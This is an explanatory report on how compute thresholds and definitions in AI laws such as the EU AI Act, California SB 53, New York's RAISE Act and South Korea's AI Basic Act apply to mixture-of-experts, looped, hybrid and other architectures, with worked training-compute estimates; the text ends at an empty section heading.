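# How well AI rules and evaluations hold up when model architectures change

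## Model architectures and the rules that depend on them

Laws on the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models usually determine which models they cover by the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act all do this. These four laws also rely on other technical concepts, such as a model's weights, "the model" as a single object, the evaluation of that object, and the event that requires a developer to file a report. Legislators wrote them when nearly all leading models were transformers, a type of neural network, and developers usually trained a model once and then left it unchanged.

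A network's architecture is the set of operations it applies to its input, their order, and their parameters. None of the four laws is limited to transformers, but their numbers and some of their vocabulary come from experience with transformers, and changing the architecture can change what those numbers mean.

### How a dense transformer processes a token

A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Large language models have billions of parameters, and some have more than a trillion. Their input is text cut into tokens, which are short words, parts of longer words or punctuation marks. Each token has its own number in a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries.

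The model first looks up the token in a table to get a vector, a list of several thousand numbers that represents the token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer performs two operations on it.

One is attention, which brings in information from the rest of the text. The layer multiplies the token's vector by three matrices of parameters and so obtains three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query q of the current token i with the key k of every token j up to and including i, and turns the comparisons into shares that add up to one:

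a(i,j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Here d is the length of the key vectors, and m runs over the same tokens as j. The output for token i is the sum of all the values v_j, each multiplied by its share a(i,j). In a sentence about a dog, the word "it" can draw most of its update from "dog". A practical drawback of attention is that the model has to store the keys and values of all the preceding text, and this store grows with every token.

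The other operation is a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a large matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second large matrix. Most of a typical model's parameters are in these blocks. The layer adds the results of both operations to the vector and passes it on. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. Software picks one entry, appends it to the text, and repeats the procedure for the next token.

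Training starts with random parameters. The model predicts the next token at every position in an enormous body of text, and the training procedure calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error and adjusts it slightly to reduce the error. Developers call this long first stage pre-training. Shorter stages follow, such as fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure strengthens behavior that scores well. The final parameter values are called the model weights, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Running the trained model is called inference, and it ordinarily doesn't change the weights.

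Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, although each rule defines which operations to include. Inference compute is the number of operations used to run the model afterwards.

A transformer of this plain kind is a dense model, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. Rules are easy to write for such a model. The parameter count roughly determines the work per token, which is about two operations for each parameter (one multiplication and one addition), plus the comparisons in attention. The number of layers is the same for every token and every customer. Everything the model has learned is in one set of weights, which stops changing when training ends.

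### Architectures that differ from the dense transformer

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameter blocks. Where a dense layer has one feed-forward block, a mixture-of-experts layer has many, called experts, and a small router that scores them for each token. The layer runs only the highest-scoring experts and combines their outputs. If a layer has 64 experts and the router picks two, only one thirty-second of the expert parameters are used for that token, and the next token may go to a different pair. The model's size can therefore be measured in two ways. The total parameter count determines how much memory it takes up, and the active parameter count, which is much smaller, determines how much arithmetic it does per token.

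Recurrent models do away with the growing store of keys and values. They carry a state of fixed size from one token to the next and update it each time. State-space models are one kind, and in their simplest form the update is

h_t = A·h_(t−1) + B·x_t, with output y_t = C·h_t

where x_t is the vector of the current token, h_t is the state, and the matrices A, B and C come from the trained parameters (in many recent versions they also vary with the token). The millionth token costs no more than the tenth. The price is that the state has to compress everything that came before it, and some of that gets lost. The state also sits awkwardly beside the idea of weights. It shapes every output, as weights do, yet it changes with each token.

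Hybrid models mix attention layers with recurrent or linear-attention layers. Linear attention replaces the exponential in the formula above with a simpler function, which lets the model combine all past keys and values into one running matrix of fixed size. The layer then behaves much like a recurrent one. A designer might place one full attention layer after every few recurrent or linear-attention layers. The full attention layers can look up an exact name or figure from far back in the text, while the others keep memory use down.

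A looped model applies the same layers several times per token. For example, running ten layers four times gives a calculation forty layers deep with the parameters of only ten layers. The number of passes can differ between training and use. An operator can raise it for a hard problem, and some designs vary it from token to token, so the model's depth is not fixed as it is in a dense transformer.

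Text-diffusion models differ mostly in how they generate text. Such a model starts with a passage in which every position is blank or scrambled, proposes tokens for all positions at once rather than one after another, keeps the most probable ones, and repeats the step for the remaining positions. It learns to do this by filling in training text in which a random share of the tokens is hidden. The operator chooses the number of steps, so the same weights can give a quick rough answer or a slower and better one. The network is often a transformer, modified so that each position can attend to later text as well as earlier text.

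A single model can combine these designs freely, for example as a hybrid that routes its tokens to experts and loops some of its layers. Learning after release doesn't depend on the design, since a developer can in principle keep updating the weights of any architecture, but it weakens the same assumption that a rule has a finished model to describe.

### The rules and their thresholds

The thresholds in these laws count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers in the format computers use for fractions. California and New York count integer operations as well. The figure is a total, so a cluster of chips that sustains 10^19 operations per second reaches 10^26 after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Commentary on the laws sometimes misstates the total as a speed. Eichen's otherwise careful guide to the Korean act, written for the privacy association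 IAPP, gives the threshold as 10^26 operations "per second", a speed that would reach the actual threshold in one second.

| Rule | What brings a model under it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Broad competence across tasks; as an indicative sign, more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text | Duties apply since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026; models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
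| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute; or designation by the European Commission | Same dates |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | Foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations; further duties if the developer's group has annual revenue above $500 million | In force since 1 January 2026 |
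| New York, RAISE Act | Same compute and revenue thresholds as California | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | AI system with at least 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute, and state-of-the-art technology, and potential for broad and significant impact on life, safety or basic rights | In force since 22 January 2026; most investigations and fines deferred for at least a year |
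| United States, Executive Order 14110 | Model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data | Signed 30 October 2023; revoked 20 January 2025 |

The two European figures have different legal weight. The lower one comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which do not bind providers, though the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on them. The Act itself defines a general-purpose model by its capabilities, as one that "displays significant generality" and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. Since nobody can list all those tasks, the Commission chose training compute as a measure that is simple to check. It started from a recital in the Act that mentions models with at least a billion parameters,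 and judged that developers typically use about 10^23 FLOP to train a model of that size on a large amount of data.

The Commission chose compute because it combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples in a single figure, which is "typically proportional" to their product. This works well for dense models, but a mixture-of-experts model that has a billion parameters and uses a tenth of them per token would need around ten times as much data to reach the same compute as a dense model of that size. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and also considers what a model can do. The definition therefore excludes a model trained with 10^24 FLOP if it can only transcribe speech, but covers a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP if it exceptionally turns out to be broadly competent.

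The higher figure, 10^25, is in the Act. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, keeps that threshold after the month's amendments. The law presumes that models above it have "high impact capabilities", which bring duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act defines these capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the field advances, but the threshold stays the same until the Commission uses its power to amend it. Architecture enters the European rules when a provider contests the presumption. The Commission strongly advises providers who do so to submit any other information that bears on the model's capabilities, and its list of examples begins with model architecture, ahead of the number of parameters. The dates in the table come from the European Commission's *Guidelines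 for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a summary page that also confirms the power to fine since August 2026.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run in which it intends to use that much compute. The statute also defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that "is adjusted through training" and helps determine how inputs become outputs. This definition affects what developers must report, because reportable incidents include unauthorised access to weights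 that leads to death or injury. It easily covers the matrices of a transformer, but it is less clear whether it covers the running state of a recurrent model, since training sets the rule by which the state changes, not the state itself.

New York's law has nearly the same text as California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the later amendment adopted California's compute and revenue thresholds. The definitions of foundation model, frontier model and model weight in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also match California's almost word for word, so a weakness in them affects both states.

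South Korea's act leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree. Park notes in *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act* (2026) that the decree covers AI systems in general, while California's law covers only general-purpose models. A very large system built for a single scientific purpose could therefore fall under the Korean rule but not the Californian one. According to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), the system must also use cutting-edge technology and be likely to have widespread and significant effects on fundamental rights. Park reads the decree as also including effects on life and physical safety. A system that uses enough compute but doesn't meet these other conditions is exempt. So is a highly capable system below the 10^26 threshold, because the rule applies only when all the conditions are met.

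The Korean government revised the decree in July 2026. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) describes changes to public procurement, support for start-ups and the definition of vulnerable groups. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, which covers the revision, still lists the same compute, technology and risk conditions. Enforcement has barely begun. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, reports that the responsible ministry is generally holding back investigations and fines during the grace period, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life.

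Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed and President Trump revoked, introduced the 10^26 threshold to American policy, and California's law repeats its phrase "integer or floating-point operations." Unlike the state laws, the order also set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Its drafters evidently thought that the danger from a given amount of compute varied by field.

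Because the thresholds differ by a factor of ten, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is subject to the EU's duties for systemic risk but falls below the compute threshold in California, New York and South Korea. Developers have already crossed the higher threshold too. Park cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI of 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, both released in 2025. Park calls such figures speculative, and they are outsiders' estimates, but the one for GPT-4.5 would have to be almost four times too high for the model to fall below the threshold. Companies' own safety policies and the voluntary White House accord use many of the same concepts as these laws.

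### Three ways a rule can fail

A change of architecture can defeat a rule of this kind in distinct ways, and they call for different repairs.

Measurement failure occurs when nobody can any longer determine the quantity a rule depends on, or when different methods give different answers. For example, two auditors might examine the same looped model, assume different numbers of passes in training, and arrive at 7 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which fall on either side of California's threshold. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares ways of estimating compute from the hardware and from the model's parameters, and lists complex architectures among the difficulties. It also discusses the need for standardised methods. These are the natural remedy, because a regulator can settle most disputes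 by publishing a convention for counting, even if the convention is somewhat arbitrary.

In a proxy failure, the quantity can be measured accurately but no longer tracks the capability or risk that the rule is about. Suppose a developer with a more efficient design spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP and obtains a model as capable as rivals that took 3 × 10^25. The European presumption then never applies to it, and more accurate counting would not change that. The rule needs a new threshold, a different quantity, or an official who can override the threshold, as the Commission can in Europe. The California Legislature acknowledged the problem in its findings, which say that models behind the frontier or from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that further legislation may then be needed. Proxies can also cover models they no longer should. A model that crossed 10^26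 in 2025 will still be a "frontier model" under California law long after it is out of date.

New architectures are only one reason a compute threshold can fail as a proxy for capability. Better training data or reinforcement learning methods can also make a model more capable for the same amount of compute, without any change to the transformer architecture. So a capable model under the threshold is weak evidence on its own that a new architecture caused the failure.

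Definition failure occurs when a term in a rule no longer picks out a clear object. If a model keeps adjusting its weights for each customer after release, there will be thousands of diverging versions within months, and it will be unclear which of them is "the model" that the developer evaluated and described in its published report. The term is already hard to apply to ordinary practice. The Commission acknowledges that distilling models, compressing them and merging their weights make it "difficult to clearly delineate a model", so it reads the word broadly and treats everything the provider does after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same model. This prevents a provider from avoiding its duties by renaming a version, but it also means that a single model in law can include versions that behave quite differently.

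One design change can cause more than one of these failures. A looped model's training compute may be hard to count, and the model may also outperform dense models with equal training compute when an operator increases the number of passes. A regulator who fixed the counting convention would then have an accurate figure but would still learn too little from it about what the model can do.

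## Counting the training compute of different architectures

The EU has published a detailed method for counting training compute in an annex to the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, which the Commission approved in draft in July 2025 and adopted that November. Providers may use any method, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and the Commission expects them to document their assumptions. This margin matters near a threshold, because a provider whose model took 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP could honestly estimate 7.8 × 10^24, and the model would then appear to fall below the threshold for systemic risk.

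The annex describes two methods. One works from the hardware and the other from the architecture.

### Counting from the hardware

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

C = N · L · H · U

N is the number of chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). L is the time they run, in seconds. H is the theoretical peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U is the average share of that peak that the chips achieve. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

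One example in the annex is a language model with a billion parameters that took 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, or 1.33 × 10^9 chip-seconds, to train. The European Commission multiplies this by a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50% to get about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%, which would place this model between 2.6 × 10^23 and 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

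The method doesn't require a description of the network, because a chip performs the same number of operations per second at a given utilisation whether it is training a transformer or a recurrent model. Erben and colleagues recommend this as the main method for regulators, partly for this reason and partly because developers can report their chip-hours without revealing their designs.

In practice the two methods are not fully independent. Erben and colleagues define utilisation (U) as the number of tokens processed per second divided by the maximum the chips could process for that architecture. Calculating that maximum requires the number of operations per token, which has to be worked out from the architecture. If a developer gets that number wrong, the error carries over into U and then into C. Monitoring software can also supply U, but it often reports the share of time a chip was busy.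 A chip can be busy almost all the time and still do less than half its peak arithmetic, because it spends much of that time moving data. The hardware method is therefore most reliable as an upper limit, since no model can have used more operations than its chips could perform at full speed.

The peak speed also depends on the number format. Chips can work with numbers of 32, 16 or 8 bits, and each halving roughly doubles the speed. The Commission counts operations the same way at any precision, so a provider that switches from 16 to 8 bits may finish in half the time but reports the same total. The provider has to use the peak speed for the format used in training, since a mistake can put the estimate off by a factor of two.

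### Counting from the architecture

The architecture method, in its general form, is:

C = number of passes during training × operations per full pass

A full pass consists of a forward pass, in which the model processes training text, and a backward pass, in which the training procedure works out how each parameter contributed to the error. The European Commission notes that essentially all of today's general-purpose models learn in this way. For "some" dense large language models with a transformer architecture, it also offers a shortcut:

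C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the total number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, counting a token each time the model sees it. In one example, the Commission multiplies 61 billion tokens by 164 repetitions to get a D of about 10 trillion.

The Commission takes the shortcut from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which used it to study how a model's accuracy improves with size, data and compute. The factor of 6 comes from the arithmetic for a single matrix. Suppose a layer multiplies an input vector x by a matrix W with m rows and n columns to get y = Wx.

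- In the forward pass, each of the mn parameters takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2mn operations.
- In the backward pass, the procedure starts with a vector g that contains the effect of each entry of y on the error. It calculates W^T·g, the effect of each entry of x, because the earlier layers need it. This takes another 2mn operations.
- It also calculates g·x^T, the effect of each parameter, and adds the result to a running total over many tokens. This takes 2mn more.

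The sum is 6mn, or six operations per parameter per token. If a developer freezes some parameters while training others, the frozen ones don't need the last calculation, so Erben and colleagues count four operations per token for each.

The derivation assumes that every parameter is used exactly once for each token, that the network does little arithmetic that doesn't involve parameters, and that every forward pass is followed by a complete backward pass. None of these assumptions holds for all neural networks.

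Even for dense models, it is not entirely clear which parameters to count. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the table in which the model looks up each token's vector, while the later Chinchilla study included them. Looking up a vector takes no multiplication, but many models use the same table again at the end to calculate the probability of each token, where each entry takes as much computation as an entry in any other matrix. The Commission counts all parameters. Including the table makes little difference in a very large model, but in a model with a billion parameters, a vocabulary of 100,000 entries and vectors of 2,000 numbers, it makes up a fifth of the total.

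Erben and colleagues compared hardware-based and parameter-based estimates of training compute for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Two reasonable estimates of the same training run can therefore differ by more than the Commission's 30% margin. They proposed that providers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, which would be about 18% away from each on average. The Commission instead lets providers choose one, which is simpler but loses a useful check, since a large gap between the two often indicates a mistake.

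### Which operations to include

The European Commission uses "training compute" in two senses. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, it means all compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, the provider must estimate cumulative compute, which as a general rule includes all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The same model can therefore have a higher total for the 10^25 threshold than for the 10^23 criterion.

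| Activity | Part of cumulative compute in the EU? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public | Yes, including samples that the provider discards |
| Earlier training of weights that the provider merges, averages or uses as a starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
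| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments that helped only through lessons for the staff | No |
| Training a parent model for distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models that score answers | No |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No |

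If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Erben and colleagues had recommended leaving synthetic data out, because developers can reuse it for other models and auditors can rarely tell which model produced it, but they acknowledged that a recital in the AI Act includes synthetic data generation in the total. They also advised against excluding particular techniques, since chip records don't separate one technique from another. The Commission still excluded several, so a provider that uses the hardware method may have to subtract, for example, the hours its cluster spent training a reward model.

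The rule on generated data matters most for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts. Erben and colleagues give the extreme case of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its search for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. An estimate based only on the training passes would miss more than 99% of the compute. Language models search far less, but the effect can still be large. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. A developer who generates ten answers of equal length and trains on one therefore uses about 26 operations per parameter for every token of that answer, of which the shortcut counts only six. This problem doesn't depend on architecture, so it also affects ordinary dense transformers.

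California's law has no comparable list. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, summarises the law's rule as requiring developers to count the compute used for both the first training run and later changes to the model. That covers the main stages of training but leaves open whether the compute used to generate synthetic data counts.

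California's statute also leaves open whether recomputation counts. To save memory, many developers discard some of the forward pass's intermediate results and calculate them again when the backward pass needs them. Recomputing everything adds a second forward pass, which raises the number of operations per parameter from six to eight. A run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP by the European count would then involve about 1.07 × 10^26 operations in the chips, which is above California's threshold if every operation counts. A court or regulator might well exclude the repeated work.

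### A mixture-of-experts model

The Chinese company DeepSeek gives unusually full figures in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Depending on which parameter count goes into the shortcut, the result is:

- with active parameters, 6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
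- with total parameters, 6 × 671 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The European threshold of 10^25 lies between them, so the choice of figure decides whether the law presumes a systemic risk.

The hardware records support the lower figure. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training on 2,048 H800 chips, or 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds. Performing 6.0 × 10^25 operations in that time would require each chip to sustain 6.2 × 10^15 operations per second. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market and is no faster at this arithmetic. The H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for much of the training. The higher figure would therefore require three times the chip's maximum speed. The lower figure requires 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second from each chip, or 35% of the 16-bit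 peak and 17% of the 8-bit peak, which is plausible for a run that mixed the two formats.

Chip-hours alone would not have proved that the model was below the threshold, because the same cluster could have performed 10^25 operations at 53% of the 8-bit peak. The chip-hours and the number of active parameters together show that it was below. The later stages of training hardly change the result, since extending the model's context and fine-tuning it took a further 124,000 GPU-hours, less than 5% of the pre-training time.

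Unused experts add no arithmetic to the backward pass either, so Erben and colleagues recommend counting only active parameters in mixture-of-experts models. The European Commission's annex does not include this advice. It limits the shortcut to dense models but defines P as the total number of parameters, so a provider that overlooks the word "dense" would overstate this model's compute by a factor of 18.

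### A looped model

The shortcut errs in the other direction for looped models. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* describes a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters that Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained on the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

The model has three parts. The first two layers, called the prelude, turn the input tokens into internal vectors. A core of four layers then runs repeatedly. Each repetition takes the prelude's output and the state from the previous repetition, and produces a new state. The first repetition starts from a random state. The last two layers, called the coda, turn the final state into a prediction. The model has only eight different layers, but with 32 repetitions each token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

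During training, Geiping and colleagues chose the number of repetitions at random for each small batch of text, so that the model would learn to work at different depths. The average was about 32, but most batches had fewer repetitions and a few had many more. To save memory and computation, they ran the backward pass through only the last eight repetitions of the core.

The researchers' first two attempts at full scale failed. In one, the internal vectors of all the tokens became nearly identical. In the other, the model learned to ignore the state it received from the previous repetition, so it predicted text no better with 32 repetitions than with one. The third attempt, which processed 795 billion tokens, succeeded after the researchers lowered the learning rate and rearranged the normalisation steps, which keep the vectors within a stable range.

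The shortcut gives 6 × 3.5 × 10^9 × 795 × 10^9 ≈ 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP for this run. To count the actual operations, one has to know where the parameters are. The prelude and the coda have about 1.5 billion, the core another 1.5 billion, and the token table, which the model also uses for its final prediction, 0.5 billion. The operations per token are then:

- forward: 2 × (1.5 + 32 × 1.5 + 0.5) billion = 100 billion
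- backward: 4 × (1.5 + 8 × 1.5 + 0.5) billion = 56 billion

Multiplying the sum, 156 billion, by 795 billion tokens gives 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. This is seven times the shortcut's result and above the 10^23 threshold at which the Commission ordinarily treats a language model as general-purpose. Geiping and colleagues also trained the same network with a single pass through its core for comparison. The shortcut is about right for that version, even though it has the same number of parameters.

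Correcting only for the repetitions would overstate the compute. If the backward pass had covered all 32, the total would have been 2.4 × 10^23, about twice the real figure. An auditor therefore has to know how the developer trained the model as well as how it works.

The hardware gives a rough check on the count from the architecture. Geiping and colleagues used 4,096 AMD chips, each performing 52 to 64 trillion operations per second, and together the chips processed 1 to 1.2 million tokens per second. That makes about 2.1 × 10^11 operations per token and 1.7 × 10^23 for the whole run. Geiping and colleagues compare the model's training compute to that of a transformer with 32 billion parameters, which would need 1.5 × 10^23 operations for the same data. Part of the difference is probably because they recalculated intermediate results to save memory, which the European count excludes. All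 three estimates are above 10^23, but the hardware figure exceeds the count from the architecture by more than the Commission's 30% margin.

Utilisation can easily mislead, as the same run shows. Geiping and colleagues report utilisation of 41% to 51% of the highest speed they could measure on these chips, 125 trillion operations per second. The H in the Commission's formula is the theoretical peak, which is 192 trillion. Combining their utilisation with the theoretical peak would overstate the compute by about half.

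### Long contexts and hybrid models

The shortcut also leaves out most of the work of attention. When a token's query meets the keys of earlier tokens, the model multiplies vectors that it has just calculated. These operations involve no parameters, so P doesn't reflect them. Kaplan and colleagues give the cost of a forward pass for one token as:

C_forward = 2N + 2 · n_layer · n_ctx · d

Here N is the number of parameters excluding embeddings, n_layer the number of layers, n_ctx the context length in tokens, and d the model's width (the length of its vectors). The second term is the number of operations used for attention. Comparing a query with one key takes about 2d operations, and adding that key's value to the output takes another 2d. On average, half the context comes before a given token, so each layer needs about 4d × n_ctx/2 = 2 · n_ctx · d operations per token.

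In the common design whose feed-forward blocks are four times as wide as its vectors, N equals 12 · n_layer · d². Dividing the attention term by 2N then gives a simple ratio:

attention cost / parameter cost = n_ctx / (12 · d)

Kaplan and colleagues considered attention a relatively small part of total compute if a model's width was more than one twelfth of its context length. At one twelfth, attention takes as much compute as all the parameters together. Most of the models in their study were far wider than that, so they could safely ignore attention's compute.

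Footnote 13 of the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines uses this condition, but lets providers take the shortcut for a dense transformer whose *number of parameters*, rather than width, is well above one twelfth of the context length. This is almost certainly a slip, since the footnote refers to the condition that Kaplan and colleagues state for width. The slip remains in the adopted guidelines. In the Slovak version, *Usmernenie k AI modelu na vseobecne ucely*, the note is now number 14 and still refers to the number of parameters, even though the Commission corrected the rounding in three of its worked examples.

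As written, the condition excludes almost nothing. One twelfth of a million-token context is about 83,000, and even a small language model has hundreds of millions of parameters. The correct condition would require vectors of more than 83,000 numbers, but the vectors in real models usually have several thousand.

Suppose a provider trains a dense transformer with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, or about 64 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. The shortcut gives 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose also that nine tenths of the tokens come in contexts of 8,192 tokens and one tenth in contexts of a million. Attention then uses 8% as much compute as the parameters in the short contexts, but ten times as much in the long ones. The true total is about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold for systemic risk, but the footnote would still allow the provider to use the shortcut.

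The general requirement of 30% accuracy still applies, and a careful provider would notice the problem. Attention alone exceeds that margin once the context is more than 3.6 times the width, or about 29,000 tokens for this model. So far the error has probably done little harm, because developers have trained mostly on shorter texts. Erben and colleagues compared the two calculations for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta. Only about 5% of its training used contexts of 131,000 tokens, and the rest used about 8,000. The detailed count was 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% more than the shortcut's 3.8 × 10^25. They recommend more detailed formulas if developers start to train mainly on contexts of over 100,000 tokens.

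Hybrid models have a smaller attention term because only their full attention layers do work that grows with the context. If one in eight of the hypothetical model's layers uses full attention and the other seventy use linear attention, n_layer in the attention term falls from 80 to 10. The recurrent or linear layers also use operations to update and read their running state, which the shortcut doesn't count, but these add little to the total. The hybrid's total comes to about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Two models with the same number of parameters and the same training data would therefore fall on different sides of the European threshold, while the shortcut would give the same figure for both.

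### Problems that better arithmetic cannot solve

The errors for mixture-of-experts models, loops and long contexts all come from the shortcut. The AI Act bases its threshold on training compute, and the general architecture method gives a usable figure in each case if the developer records active parameters, repetitions and context lengths. The European Commission could prevent most of these mistakes without changing the Act, by correcting a footnote and adding a few worked examples to its guidelines. Other problems come from the definitions, and two specialists with complete records could still disagree about those.

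For models below the level of systemic risk, the Commission counts compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", which can be read in two ways for the looped model. In an average batch, the backward pass skipped the first 24 of the model's 32 repetitions. A provider could argue that those repetitions only prepared the state and did not directly contribute to any update. Without them, the total is 6 × 14 billion × 795 billion ≈ 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the 10^23 criterion. The broader reading, which includes them, is more convincing because the updates depend on the state they produced and the Commission's own formula includes all the operations of a full pass. But the phrase was evidently written for networks in which every forward step has a matching backward step.

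It is also unclear whether developers should count the operations that a calculation requires or those that their chips perform. Attention software may calculate comparisons with later tokens and then discard them, which doubles the work. Programs for training linear-attention layers often do extra arithmetic so that the chip can process many tokens in parallel. Two developers could therefore train identical models and report different totals. The Commission excludes recomputation, which in effect means counting only the required operations in that case, but it has not stated a general principle.

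When a model uses different arithmetic, it is less clear what should count as an operation. BitNet is a transformer design whose weights take only two values, so additions and subtractions replace most multiplications. Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor 6 could fall to as little as 0.16 for such models. They base this on energy use, since a multiplication and an addition take 7.66 picojoules in an ordinary 16-bit transformer and 0.20 in BitNet. But the Commission's rule counts every operation equally, however much energy it uses. If the additions use integers, it is also unclear whether they count under the AI Act, whose threshold refers to floating-point operations. California avoids this question by including integer operations. For now the effect is limited, because developers usually train such models with a more precise copy of the weights and calculate the backward pass in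 floating-point numbers.

When a model keeps learning after release, it is unclear when to stop counting its training compute. The recital on cumulative compute refers to activities that enhance a model's capabilities "prior to deployment", whereas the Commission's general rule includes compute that "will contribute" to them. California's law includes subsequent modifications. Suppose a developer releases a model after 9 × 10^24 FLOP of training and then uses 10^22 FLOP a day to update its weights. The model would reach the European threshold in 100 days if training after release counts, and would never reach it otherwise.

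## Whether equal training compute still means equal capability

An exact count of training compute helps a regulator only if it indicates what the finished model can do. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, argue that it does, well enough to serve as a legal trigger. Their case has four premises:

1. More training compute lowers a model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text.
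2. Lower loss brings more capability.
3. More capability brings more risk, because misuse can do greater damage and more people come to rely on the model.
4. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts, so duties can apply before the model exists.

The link between compute and loss rests on regularities that researchers call scaling laws. For a given design, loss L falls with compute C roughly as

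L(C) = E + a · C^(−b)

E is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers fit a and b to experiments. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that b was 0.093 for small modern transformers. At that value, ten times as much compute removes about 19% of the loss above E.

Equal training compute may not mean equal capability when architectures differ. The values of a and b apply to one architecture, trained in one way on one kind of data, and another architecture has its own values. Heim and Koessler argue that developers can't easily evade a compute threshold because using less compute gives them a weaker model, but they say this holds "for a given model architecture and training algorithm".

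The link between loss and capability is weaker to begin with. Heim and Koessler mention tasks on which larger models did worse, at least for a while, and abilities that seemed to appear suddenly although loss had fallen smoothly. Some of that suddenness comes from scoring answers as either right or wrong, as in mathematics. The link between capability and risk depends mostly on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Because each link is imperfect, Heim and Koessler call compute only a "very crude proxy" for risk. If each of the three correlations were 0.9 and their errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.73.

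Architecture matters least for the last premise. Companies plan large runs carefully because they are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. A company knows its own design, so it can calculate the number of operations in advance. The exception is a model that keeps learning after release, because it has no final total to estimate.

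### Effective compute

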